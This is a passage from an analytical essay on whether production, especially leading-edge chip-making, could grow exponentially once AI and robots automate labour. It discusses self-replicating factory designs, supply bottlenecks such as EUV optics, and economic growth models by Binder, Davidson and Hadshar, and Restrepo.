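AI chip designers can also grow quickly by using wafers that now go into phones and PCs, but no other industry has factories that could switch to making EUV mirrors. Production machines were also easier to get in the 1940s because many American companies made machine tools, and together they increased their output roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942. That supports the view that machine makers can expand quickly when someone else bears the risk. But those companies could share designs and hand work to ordinary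 machine shops, whereas an EUV machine depends on a few suppliers whose skills take years to learn. A government guarantee today could persuade ASML and ZEISS to build workshops and train specialists sooner, but it would probably take much longer to raise output than such guarantees did in 1940.

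## Whether a production system can make all of its own parts

However much Terafab made for itself, it couldn't add leading-edge capacity faster than ASML delivered EUV machines. Engineers who study self-reproducing machines have worked on the same problem since the 1940s. They use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make.

### Von Neumann's machine

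Besides his model of a growing economy, von Neumann designed a machine that could build copies of itself, which he described in lectures in Illinois in 1949. It has four components:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a coded description
- a copier, which copies descriptions
- a controller, which switches the other two on and off
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

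In one version, the copier first turns the description into three copies. The constructor uses up one while it builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the second to the new machine, and the old machine keeps the third. Because the machine both follows the description and copies it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, note that living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Ribosomes act as the constructor, enzymes as the copier, and DNA as the description.

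If the description also includes another machine, the system builds one with each copy of itself, much as a growing factory also makes products. Von Neumann thought that below a certain size, machines can build only things simpler than themselves. He guessed the threshold was in the millions of parts.

Von Neumann's design shows that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction. But the machine floats in an unlimited supply of finished parts, which it only has to identify and join together. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted, he had thrown out half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half". For a chip factory, making the parts is surely the more important half.

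### How one missing part makes growth linear

Suppose that each new unit of a system needs an amount v of something the system can't make, and that outside suppliers deliver V a year. The system can then add at most

V ÷ v units a year

If V and v are fixed, growth eventually becomes linear, no matter how quickly the system makes everything else.

A 100-ton factory that can make 99% of its own weight needs one ton of outside parts for each copy of itself. If suppliers deliver 100 tons of these parts a year, that is enough for 100 new factories. If the number of factories would double every year with unlimited outside parts, it would grow from one to 128 in seven years, and then by only 100 a year.

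| System | Factories after 10 years | After 20 years | Growth in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% self-sufficient | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 99%, fixed outside supply | 428 | 1,428 | 8% |
| 99.9%, fixed outside supply | 1,024 | 11,024 | 10% |
| 99%, outside supply grows 10% a year | 706 | 4,840 | 14% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% delays the linear phase by about three years and makes the line ten times as steep. When the outside supply grows, the number of factories eventually grows at the same rate, as the number of plants did in the earlier example with the specialists.

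A stockpile of outside parts doesn't help for long. With ten years' supply, the 99% system could keep doubling for only three more years. Continual redesign can do more. Halving v once doubles the slope of the line, but if engineers cut v by 10% every year, V ÷ v rises by 11% a year, and growth becomes exponential even with a fixed outside supply.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how a 100-ton "seed" would land with robots to pave a site and put up a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract metals and other materials from it, cast and machine them into parts, and assemble the parts into more factory equipment.

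The group assumed that the seed could make its own weight in a year, then estimated that the equipment for this would weigh 63 to 146 tons, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed. Because the study assumed the growth rate, it is weak evidence about how fast such a factory could grow.

Its most striking forecast is an output of about a million tons a year after ten working years, each of which the table behind the forecast counts as two calendar years. The forecast assumes that every new machine starts work as soon as it is built, without waiting for the rest of the new factory. Freitas and Merkle show that this assumption raises the growth factor per working year from 2 to about 2.72, the constant e. With plain doubling, output after ten working years would be 51,200 tons.

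The group also tried to determine whether the factory could make all of its own parts. It had to make every kind of part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. Wherever it fell short, it would need another machine, which might itself contain parts the factory couldn't make. The list of required parts eventually ends if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind, and grows forever if the average is 1 or more. With an average of 0.8, an initial list of 100 kinds grows to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500, and with 0.95 it grows to 2,000.

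For raw materials, the group calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of its own weight.

| Design | Chemical elements needed | Soil per kilogram for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Based on average US consumption of materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Based on US industry in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three designs get more than 90% of their materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The rest is expensive because it includes elements that are very rare on the Moon, so Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that importing the last 5–10% from Earth may be cheaper. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts" because the system needs them only in small amounts but can't make them.

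Imports make sense for one factory but would limit a growing population of them. If each copy needed 5 tons from Earth, 512 factories would need 2,560 tons to double in number. That is about 100 Apollo missions in one working year, using the study's rough figure for what each mission could carry.

The usual examples of vitamin parts are ball bearings, precision instruments and, above all, microelectronics. The lunar factory was supposed to make its own electronics, but the estimate of 63 to 146 tons doesn't include the equipment to make them. The omission is serious because a single modern EUV machine weighs more than the entire seed.

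### Feynman's machine shop

The engineer Carl Feynman proposes a much smaller system, the Autofac, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. It would be a metal box about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI model in a distant data centre would run it. Given 60 kilograms of steel and other supplies, the Autofac would build a copy of itself in about five weeks.

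Feynman starts from an estimate that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary machine shop. The Autofac's machines are a fifth of normal size, so a cutting tool moving at the usual speed has a fifth as far to go and finishes in a fifth of the time. Working around the clock cuts the time to a quarter of that, but Feynman assumes the robot arms are half as quick as a person, which doubles it. The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year. Since small machines reproduce fastest, the best plan is to multiply them first and build full-sized ones only at the end.

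The scaling argument is plausible for cutting metal, but not for every process. Feynman notes that ovens and electric motors don't shrink well, and that a steel mill has to be large because a small mass of molten steel cools too fast. The argument helps even less with chips, because the patterns on a chip are already tiny and a smaller EUV machine wouldn't print them any faster.

By weight, the Autofac is 98% steel and lubricants. The other 2% is a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which includes copper wire, abrasives and all the electronics. Feynman imagines putting one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and having a thousand after a year and a billion after three, which would take a billion starter packs.

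Suppose instead that suppliers could make only a million packs a year. The Autofacs would be using the whole supply after about 19 months, when there were just under 100,000 of them. From then on their number would grow by a million a year, so reaching a billion would take about a thousand years.

Several readers of the post thought that most of the difficulty lay in the starter pack. One also objected that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper overall than steel, so a machine that avoids them would be less efficient. Feynman accepts some inefficiency in return for faster reproduction, as long as the machine's products are worth more than its inputs. That trade is reasonable if the goal is growth, but the machine would still need chips. The starter pack doesn't include the chips in the data centre, which many Autofacs could share, but a billion Autofacs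 would need a lot of them.

### Bacteria, algae and duckweed

Living things already do what these designs propose. In ideal conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes and the fastest algae in a few hours. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* says that duckweed, a small floating plant, collects its own solar energy and can double in a day or two. The commenter argues from this that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year to generate as much energy as it took to make.

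That argument is sound, but it concerns what is physically possible and is only weak evidence about the factories that companies could build in the next decade or two. Like Feynman's small machines, cells are fast partly because nothing inside them has far to travel. They also assemble themselves from a few common elements in water, without needing ultra-pure silicon or mirrors polished to the width of an atom. Their closure also depends on where they live. Bacteria are about half carbon by dry weight, while the lunar soil in the NASA study contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so making a kilogram of dry bacteria would take the carbon from almost five tons of soil.

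The V ÷ v limit also applies to living things. If a laboratory feeds bacteria a fixed amount of sugar per hour, they multiply exponentially until they eat it as fast as it arrives, and then their total mass grows roughly linearly. Space can also be the scarce input. A square metre of duckweed that doubles every two days covers a pond of 1,000 square metres in 20 days and then has to stop. Freitas and Merkle describe a milder limit for identical factories spreading over flat ground. Those in the middle run out of room, so only those at the edge can reproduce, and growth becomes quadratic.

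### What the chip industry gets from outside

No company comes close to making everything it needs. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. To reproduce itself, the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, in which robots would build other robots with only about 100 people supervising. Even that plant had to get its steel and chips from elsewhere.

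Freitas and Merkle also cite an argument that American factories as a group must be able to reproduce themselves, because other factories built them. The United States can no longer do this alone, since it depends on the Netherlands for EUV machines and on Taiwan for most leading-edge chips. The world economy still can, because it gets nothing from outside except raw materials, energy and people.

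The example of the 99% system assumes a fixed V, but almost everything the chip industry buys comes from another industry that could also expand.

EUV optics are the clearest example of a part that could hold the industry back, since ASML can't ship more machines than ZEISS makes mirrors for. Mirrors are hard to stockpile while ASML can sell every machine it makes. Faster machines help more, because they need fewer mirrors per wafer. Going from 230 to 330 wafers an hour would cut that number by 30%. Chipmakers can also print some layers without EUV, though less efficiently.

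Pure materials are easier to replace. Silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth, and although it is hard to purify, manufacturers could build more plants to do it. But some materials depend on unusual deposits. Much of the quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers can keep a reserve, and synthetic quartz is a possible but more expensive substitute. In the lunar calculations, a factory with poorer sources has to process much more material, but it can still get what it needs.

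A lunar factory or an Autofac would have to import advanced chips as a "vitamin part", because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. The chip industry already has that equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons contains only a few ounces of chips, so the industry needs very little of its own output to build more machines.

Those chips don't have to be the newest either. ASML built its first EUV machines before anyone could make chips with them, so those machines can't have depended on EUV-made chips. Older chips could also control most factory equipment. Older chips are a poorer substitute in AI data centres, where it takes about two and a half H100s to replace one B300. If AI and robots took over the work people do in fabs and at toolmakers, each new factory would need AI chips to run it, and the industry would have to use a much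 larger share of its own output.

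## How fast production could double once human labour is not needed

If machines could do all the work in mines, factories and workshops, nobody would have to train engineers or technicians before expanding production. Two sets of estimates suggest that production as a whole could then double about once a year. Neither set models advanced chips in detail, so they are a better guide to how fast the chip industry's ordinary suppliers could grow than to how fast the chip industry itself could.

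### From better-directed workers to robot factories

*The industrial explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then controls robots that replace them, and finally runs machines small enough to build things on an atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and their methods are simple.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI brings all workers and firms up to roughly these levels, and that office workers who lose their jobs to AI double the manual workforce. Output would then be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times today's, which they round to ten.

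That is probably too high, because the factors overlap. Some firms are the best partly because they have better workers. The chip industry would also gain less than most industries, since TSMC and ASML already lead their fields. The gain also comes only once, so a tenfold increase spread over five years would look like growth of 58% a year, but only for those five years.

Growth can compound in the second stage because robots build more robots. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, a growth rate of about 12% a year. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that fully automated factories with today's physical technology could double in about one year.

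Their preferred method compares the value of factories' buildings and equipment with the value the factories add in a year. For American manufacturers the ratio is about two to one, so they need about two years to produce the value of their own capital. Robots would cost something to run, but the factories could work day and night, and better management by AI might raise output two to four times. With these adjustments, the doubling time falls to a year or less. The ratio covers only manufacturing, though, and the factories would also need more mines and power stations.

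The other method estimates the doubling time from how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive could earn $240,000, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory, which is normally spread over many years of production. If a factory usually takes ten years to pay off and the number of factories has to double every year, each robot has to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering might bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. It is also based on today's wages, which would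 probably fall if robots became plentiful.

They expect growth to speed up after that, because industries get better at making things as they make more of them. In the American economy as a whole, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots follow the same pattern, their growth rate doubles after every three doublings in their number:

| Period | Time per doubling | Robots at the end, starting from 1 |
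|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 12 months | 8 |
| Next 18 months | 6 months | 64 |
| Next 9 months | 3 months | 512 |

This is faster than exponential growth. With p = 4/3 in the formula kxᵖ, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so the pattern has to break down before then. Davidson and Hadshar look to animals for a limit on how fast robots could double. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. The robots in the table would be doubling as fast as rats after nine doublings.

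The figure of three doublings is very uncertain. It ranges from 1 to 10 in the industries studied, but is only about 0.2 for computer chips. These figures also come from decades in which engineers had time to learn from each generation of products, so they may not hold when production grows 512-fold in five years.

### What the accounts of American industry imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer with far more detailed data. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses official 2017 figures for 398 American industries to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself.

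To replace human labour, he adds an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, about as many hours as four people. He uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight H100s can replace about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

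The table shows the self-reproduction rate as he adds complications one at a time. The rates are continuously compounded, as in the lag equation, so 0.59 means growth of 80% a year.

| | Today's operating hours | Staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and data centres replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and oil wells need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
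| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns, because robots can work through the night but machines still need maintenance. If that economy reinvested all its output, it would double every 9 to 14 months.

Longer operating hours make more difference than any of the costs he adds except consumption. But they would do little for leading-edge fabs. EUV machines already run 90% of the time in Patel's estimate, so AI can't get much more out of them by working nights and weekends.

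Today's economy grows far more slowly than even the lowest rate in the table. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more would achieve little, because there would be no workers for the additional factories.

By his own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth substantially, although he also says there that it wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. With factories staffed around the clock, and ignoring lags and mining costs, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, so the economy would double in 18 months instead of 10 or 11. Growth would still be exponential and extremely fast by any historical standard.

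### Consumption, metals and energy

If people consume half of what the economy makes, it grows about half as fast. Binder expects competition to keep consumption down. For example, if two countries start out equal and could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

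Some readers doubted that anyone would want so much output, and one couldn't see who would buy cars that fast. Others replied that an arms race can absorb any amount of production, and that an economy growing this fast would mostly make machines for its own factories. That is possible, but chipmakers have so far been reluctant to build factories without firm orders. If the owners of a robot economy were equally reluctant, it would grow well below its maximum rate.

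Metals are unlikely to slow growth much. If the economy were five times as large, copper mines would need about twice as much capital per ton because the ore would be poorer. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Energy is a bigger problem. The world has about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil left, and building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. There is much more coal, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. The table shows the rates that would result if a single source supplied all the electricity and electricity replaced fossil fuels, using projected costs for 2030. These rates leave out construction lags.

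| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

A reader objected that four hours of batteries can't keep a solar-powered economy running reliably, and Binder agreed. Solar power with enough storage would therefore be slower than the table suggests, unless factories could shut down at night. They would then lose some of the benefit of automation, and fabs would be especially hard to run that way, since wafers spend months in production.

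### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow this fast only with the right mix of industries, which the American economy doesn't have. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% to 19.5%.

Binder therefore simulated the change, starting with today's mix of industries on the day machines can do all the work. He combined the industries into 71 groups to keep the calculation manageable. Consumption stays at its present level, and all other output goes into expansion. He measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply. The table leaves out construction lags.

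| Utility output | Today's operating hours | Staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With factories working around the clock, the first doubling of production takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The doublings get faster because machine makers become a larger part of the economy.

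Construction lags and ordinary levels of saving slow the doubling. The next table shows the time to the first doubling, again assuming that factories work around the clock.

| Most that the economy invests | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers a doubling time of four to five years most plausible. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't shorten it, because the industries that make capital goods would already be expanding as fast as they could.

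Growth would look unremarkable in the early years. If utility output takes 4.3 years to double, it grows by an average of 17% a year, not much more than the 14% that SEMI forecasts for leading-edge chip capacity. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, an average of 35% a year. AI chips have followed the opposite pattern, with very fast growth at first, so you can't infer the long-run rate from the first few years in either case.

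The simulation starts from full automation, so it leaves out the years in which companies would still be learning to use robots. But the economy may already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the wait.

### Other ways of making things

The estimate of a yearly doubling assumes that robots use the methods American companies used in 2017. In a later calculation, Binder lets the methods change, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. His central estimate is then a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means production doubles every four to eight months.

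The change he trusts most is to stop making things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs. If AI has also shortened construction times, this raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Managing every plant more like the best ones raises it a little more.

Cheaper equipment could raise the growth rate further. A company today may sensibly buy a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubles every year, that machine will be a negligible part of production for almost all its life, so a cheaper, less durable one is often better. Factories could also go back to using more labour and fewer machines, since robot labour would be cheap. Together these changes give a rate of about 1.3 to 1.4.

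The highest figures come from reviving old methods. A steelworks in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less capital per ton of steel. Binder compares the methods used to make 97 products in five different years between 1947 and 2017, and models production using the fastest method for each. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a rate of up to 1.84. Using only the most reliable comparisons and removing offices and the like gives a rate of 1.12.

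Binder describes the estimate as a mixture of many effects, each uncertain, and warns readers not to take the figures for replacing machines with labour too seriously. The limits on how cheaply companies could build equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The yearly doubling is based on much better data.

Old methods also can't make modern chips. The model always uses 2017 methods for robots and computing hardware. If everything else could double every six months, chips would be more likely to limit growth.

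### Whether chips would hold everything else back

The reader who suspected that leading-edge chips would be the main constraint on Binder's economy thought they probably wouldn't prevent very fast growth, but considered the question open. It depends on whether spending can expand a very complex industry with long delivery times quickly enough. Chips might also become the limit only after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

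Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital and that more factories can make up for long delivery times. He based this reply on an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth.

His point about delivery times is correct. Suppose an input makes up 1% of the economy's capital and takes five years longer to produce than everything else. In Binder's method, the lag multiplies the amount of capital tied up in that input by e^(5g), where g is the growth rate. An economy that would otherwise grow at 0.59 then has to satisfy

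g × (0.99 + 0.01 × e^(5g)) = 0.59

which gives a g of about 0.52. The doubling time rises from 14 months to 16. A very slow step does little harm if it is a small part of the total and companies can start as many projects as they like.

Chips' small share of costs is much less reassuring if other inputs can't replace them. The share is small at the price chips sell for when they are available. If every robot needs chips and no more are available, additional steel is useless, and the price of chips rises until they are no longer a small share of costs. The chip shortage of 2021 hurt carmakers in this way, although chips are a small part of the price of a car.

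The next table shows the effect of a limit on growth, assuming the economy could otherwise grow by 80% a year, starts out using a tenth of the world's chip output, and needs chips in proportion to its size.

| Chip output grows by | Chips become the limit after | Size of the economy by then | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount each year, starting at 20% | 5.1 years | 20 times the start | 10% a year and falling |
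| 20% a year | 5.6 years | 28 times | 20% a year |
| 50% a year | 12.5 years | about 1,600 times | 50% a year |
| 80% a year or more | never | – | 80% a year |

In the first two rows, the economy doubles more than four times before it runs short of chips, which fits the suggestion that chips would become the limit only after the fourth doubling. Whether chip output grows linearly or by 20% a year has little effect on when the shortage begins, but matters a great deal afterwards. If chips also became 30% more powerful each year, as they have been, making 20% more wafers a year would increase computing power by 56% a year, and the shortage would come many years later.

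### How many chips an automated economy needs

The starting share in that table depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one H100 replaces about 16 people, so replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 10 million H100s. The industry had already sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that estimate is right, the supply of chips would not limit the first few doublings.

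But plausible estimates for the human brain span four orders of magnitude. If the right figure were a hundred times higher, the same workforce would need a billion H100s. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, though he expects AI to become more efficient quickly enough that the slowdown wouldn't last.

High costs alone wouldn't stop growth. AI companies could afford to pay far more for EUV machines. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that they might also gladly pay double to get power generation sooner, since it is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. In *GATE*, expanding computing hardware by 80% a year makes each unit cost about seven times the normal price. Binder's economy still doubles every 18 months even when robots and chips cost ten times as much.

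Paying more helps only if suppliers can make more. One participant in the discussion suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand. An automated economy could then use more of the older chips, spending more on equipment and electricity. The result would be closer to Binder's case of high computing costs than to a hard limit.

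### What the model would need to include

Binder's data list many industries separately but don't give the capital of each one, so he uses about 70 broader groups and assumes that every industry in a group needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output. This treats a fab as needing no more capital than an average electronics maker, although it needs far more. The simulation of the transition is even less detailed, because it combines the industries themselves into 71 groups.

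Adding a separate industry for EUV machines would correct part of this. The model would need figures for that industry's optics, lasers, clean rooms and assembly time, and separate figures for the industries that supply it. The long-run growth rate would probably fall only a little, as in the five-year lag example, but the transition could change much more. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and the simulation would show how many times that output would have to double before chips stopped limiting the other industries.

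Even then, the model would include only what goes into an EUV machine today, so it couldn't show how quickly robots would learn to polish mirrors that only a few specialists can make now. If robots could learn this as soon as they could do other skilled work, making EUV machines would be one more industry in the loop. If it took them ten years longer, the specialists would be a scarce input from outside the loop, and would eventually limit the growth of everything that needs leading-edge chips.

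Learning to run new fabs raises a similar problem. In his later calculation, Binder allows extra time for chip factories and other complex plants to get production working, and assumes that AI could make this about three times as fast. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the time needed to solve yield problems at one to two years. A threefold speed-up would cut that to between four and eight months, which leaves time for only a few rounds of tests on real wafers. This is a good reason to doubt the threefold speed-up, but a smaller speed-up would by itself only lengthen the lag, and growth would remain exponential.

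### An economy that follows its computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives computing power a much larger role. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, unless the task becomes infinitely valuable. Growing food, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Once AI can do every bottleneck task, and there is enough computing power to run it, output approaches

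Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power that would replace its human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. The full version has another term for work that AI leaves to people, but that term doesn't grow. Since H is fixed, it matters less as Q grows, and output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

If AI can also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, at

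growth rate of output = growth rate of Q × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a β of 2, computing power that grows by 20% a year makes output grow by 30%. Restrepo concludes that growth doesn't explode unless computing power does.

This seems to contradict Binder, where data centres are only 0.5% of output. The results differ because each model leaves out a different constraint. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need and, for physical work, treats Q as a bundle of computing power and energy, so factories and machine tools never run short. Binder counts the factories and machine tools but assumes that the chip industry can expand along with everything else. In a real economy, the chip industry and the stock of factories and machine tools would both have to grow, and the slower of the two would eventually limit overall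 growth.

Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing power as given, so it can't settle whether chip-making grows linearly or exponentially, but it shows how much output growth would depend on the answer. If fab capacity grew linearly and chips lasted five years, installed computing power would eventually grow linearly too, and so would output. Automated science wouldn't restore exponential growth. With a β of 2, output would grow as the square of time, and its growth rate would keep falling.

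### How likely any of this is

In an introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculations assume full automation without estimating whether or when it will happen. They also give the fastest growth that the production methods allow, which an economy reaches only if its owners want it.

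Binder argues separately that it would happen if AI could do all the work. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. AI would probably have learned the remaining task by then. This argument works well for a task most people can learn, such as inspecting parts, but badly for EUV optics, because a displaced office worker can't become a mirror specialist in a few months.

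He also thinks laws could slow such growth but not prevent it. A country that banned robots would fall behind one that allowed them, and almost any country has enough raw materials for a large industrial base. Leading-edge chips are the main exception. As long as ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, a few governments could slow the growth of robot economies elsewhere by extending the export restrictions that already apply to China, unless those economies could manage with older chips.
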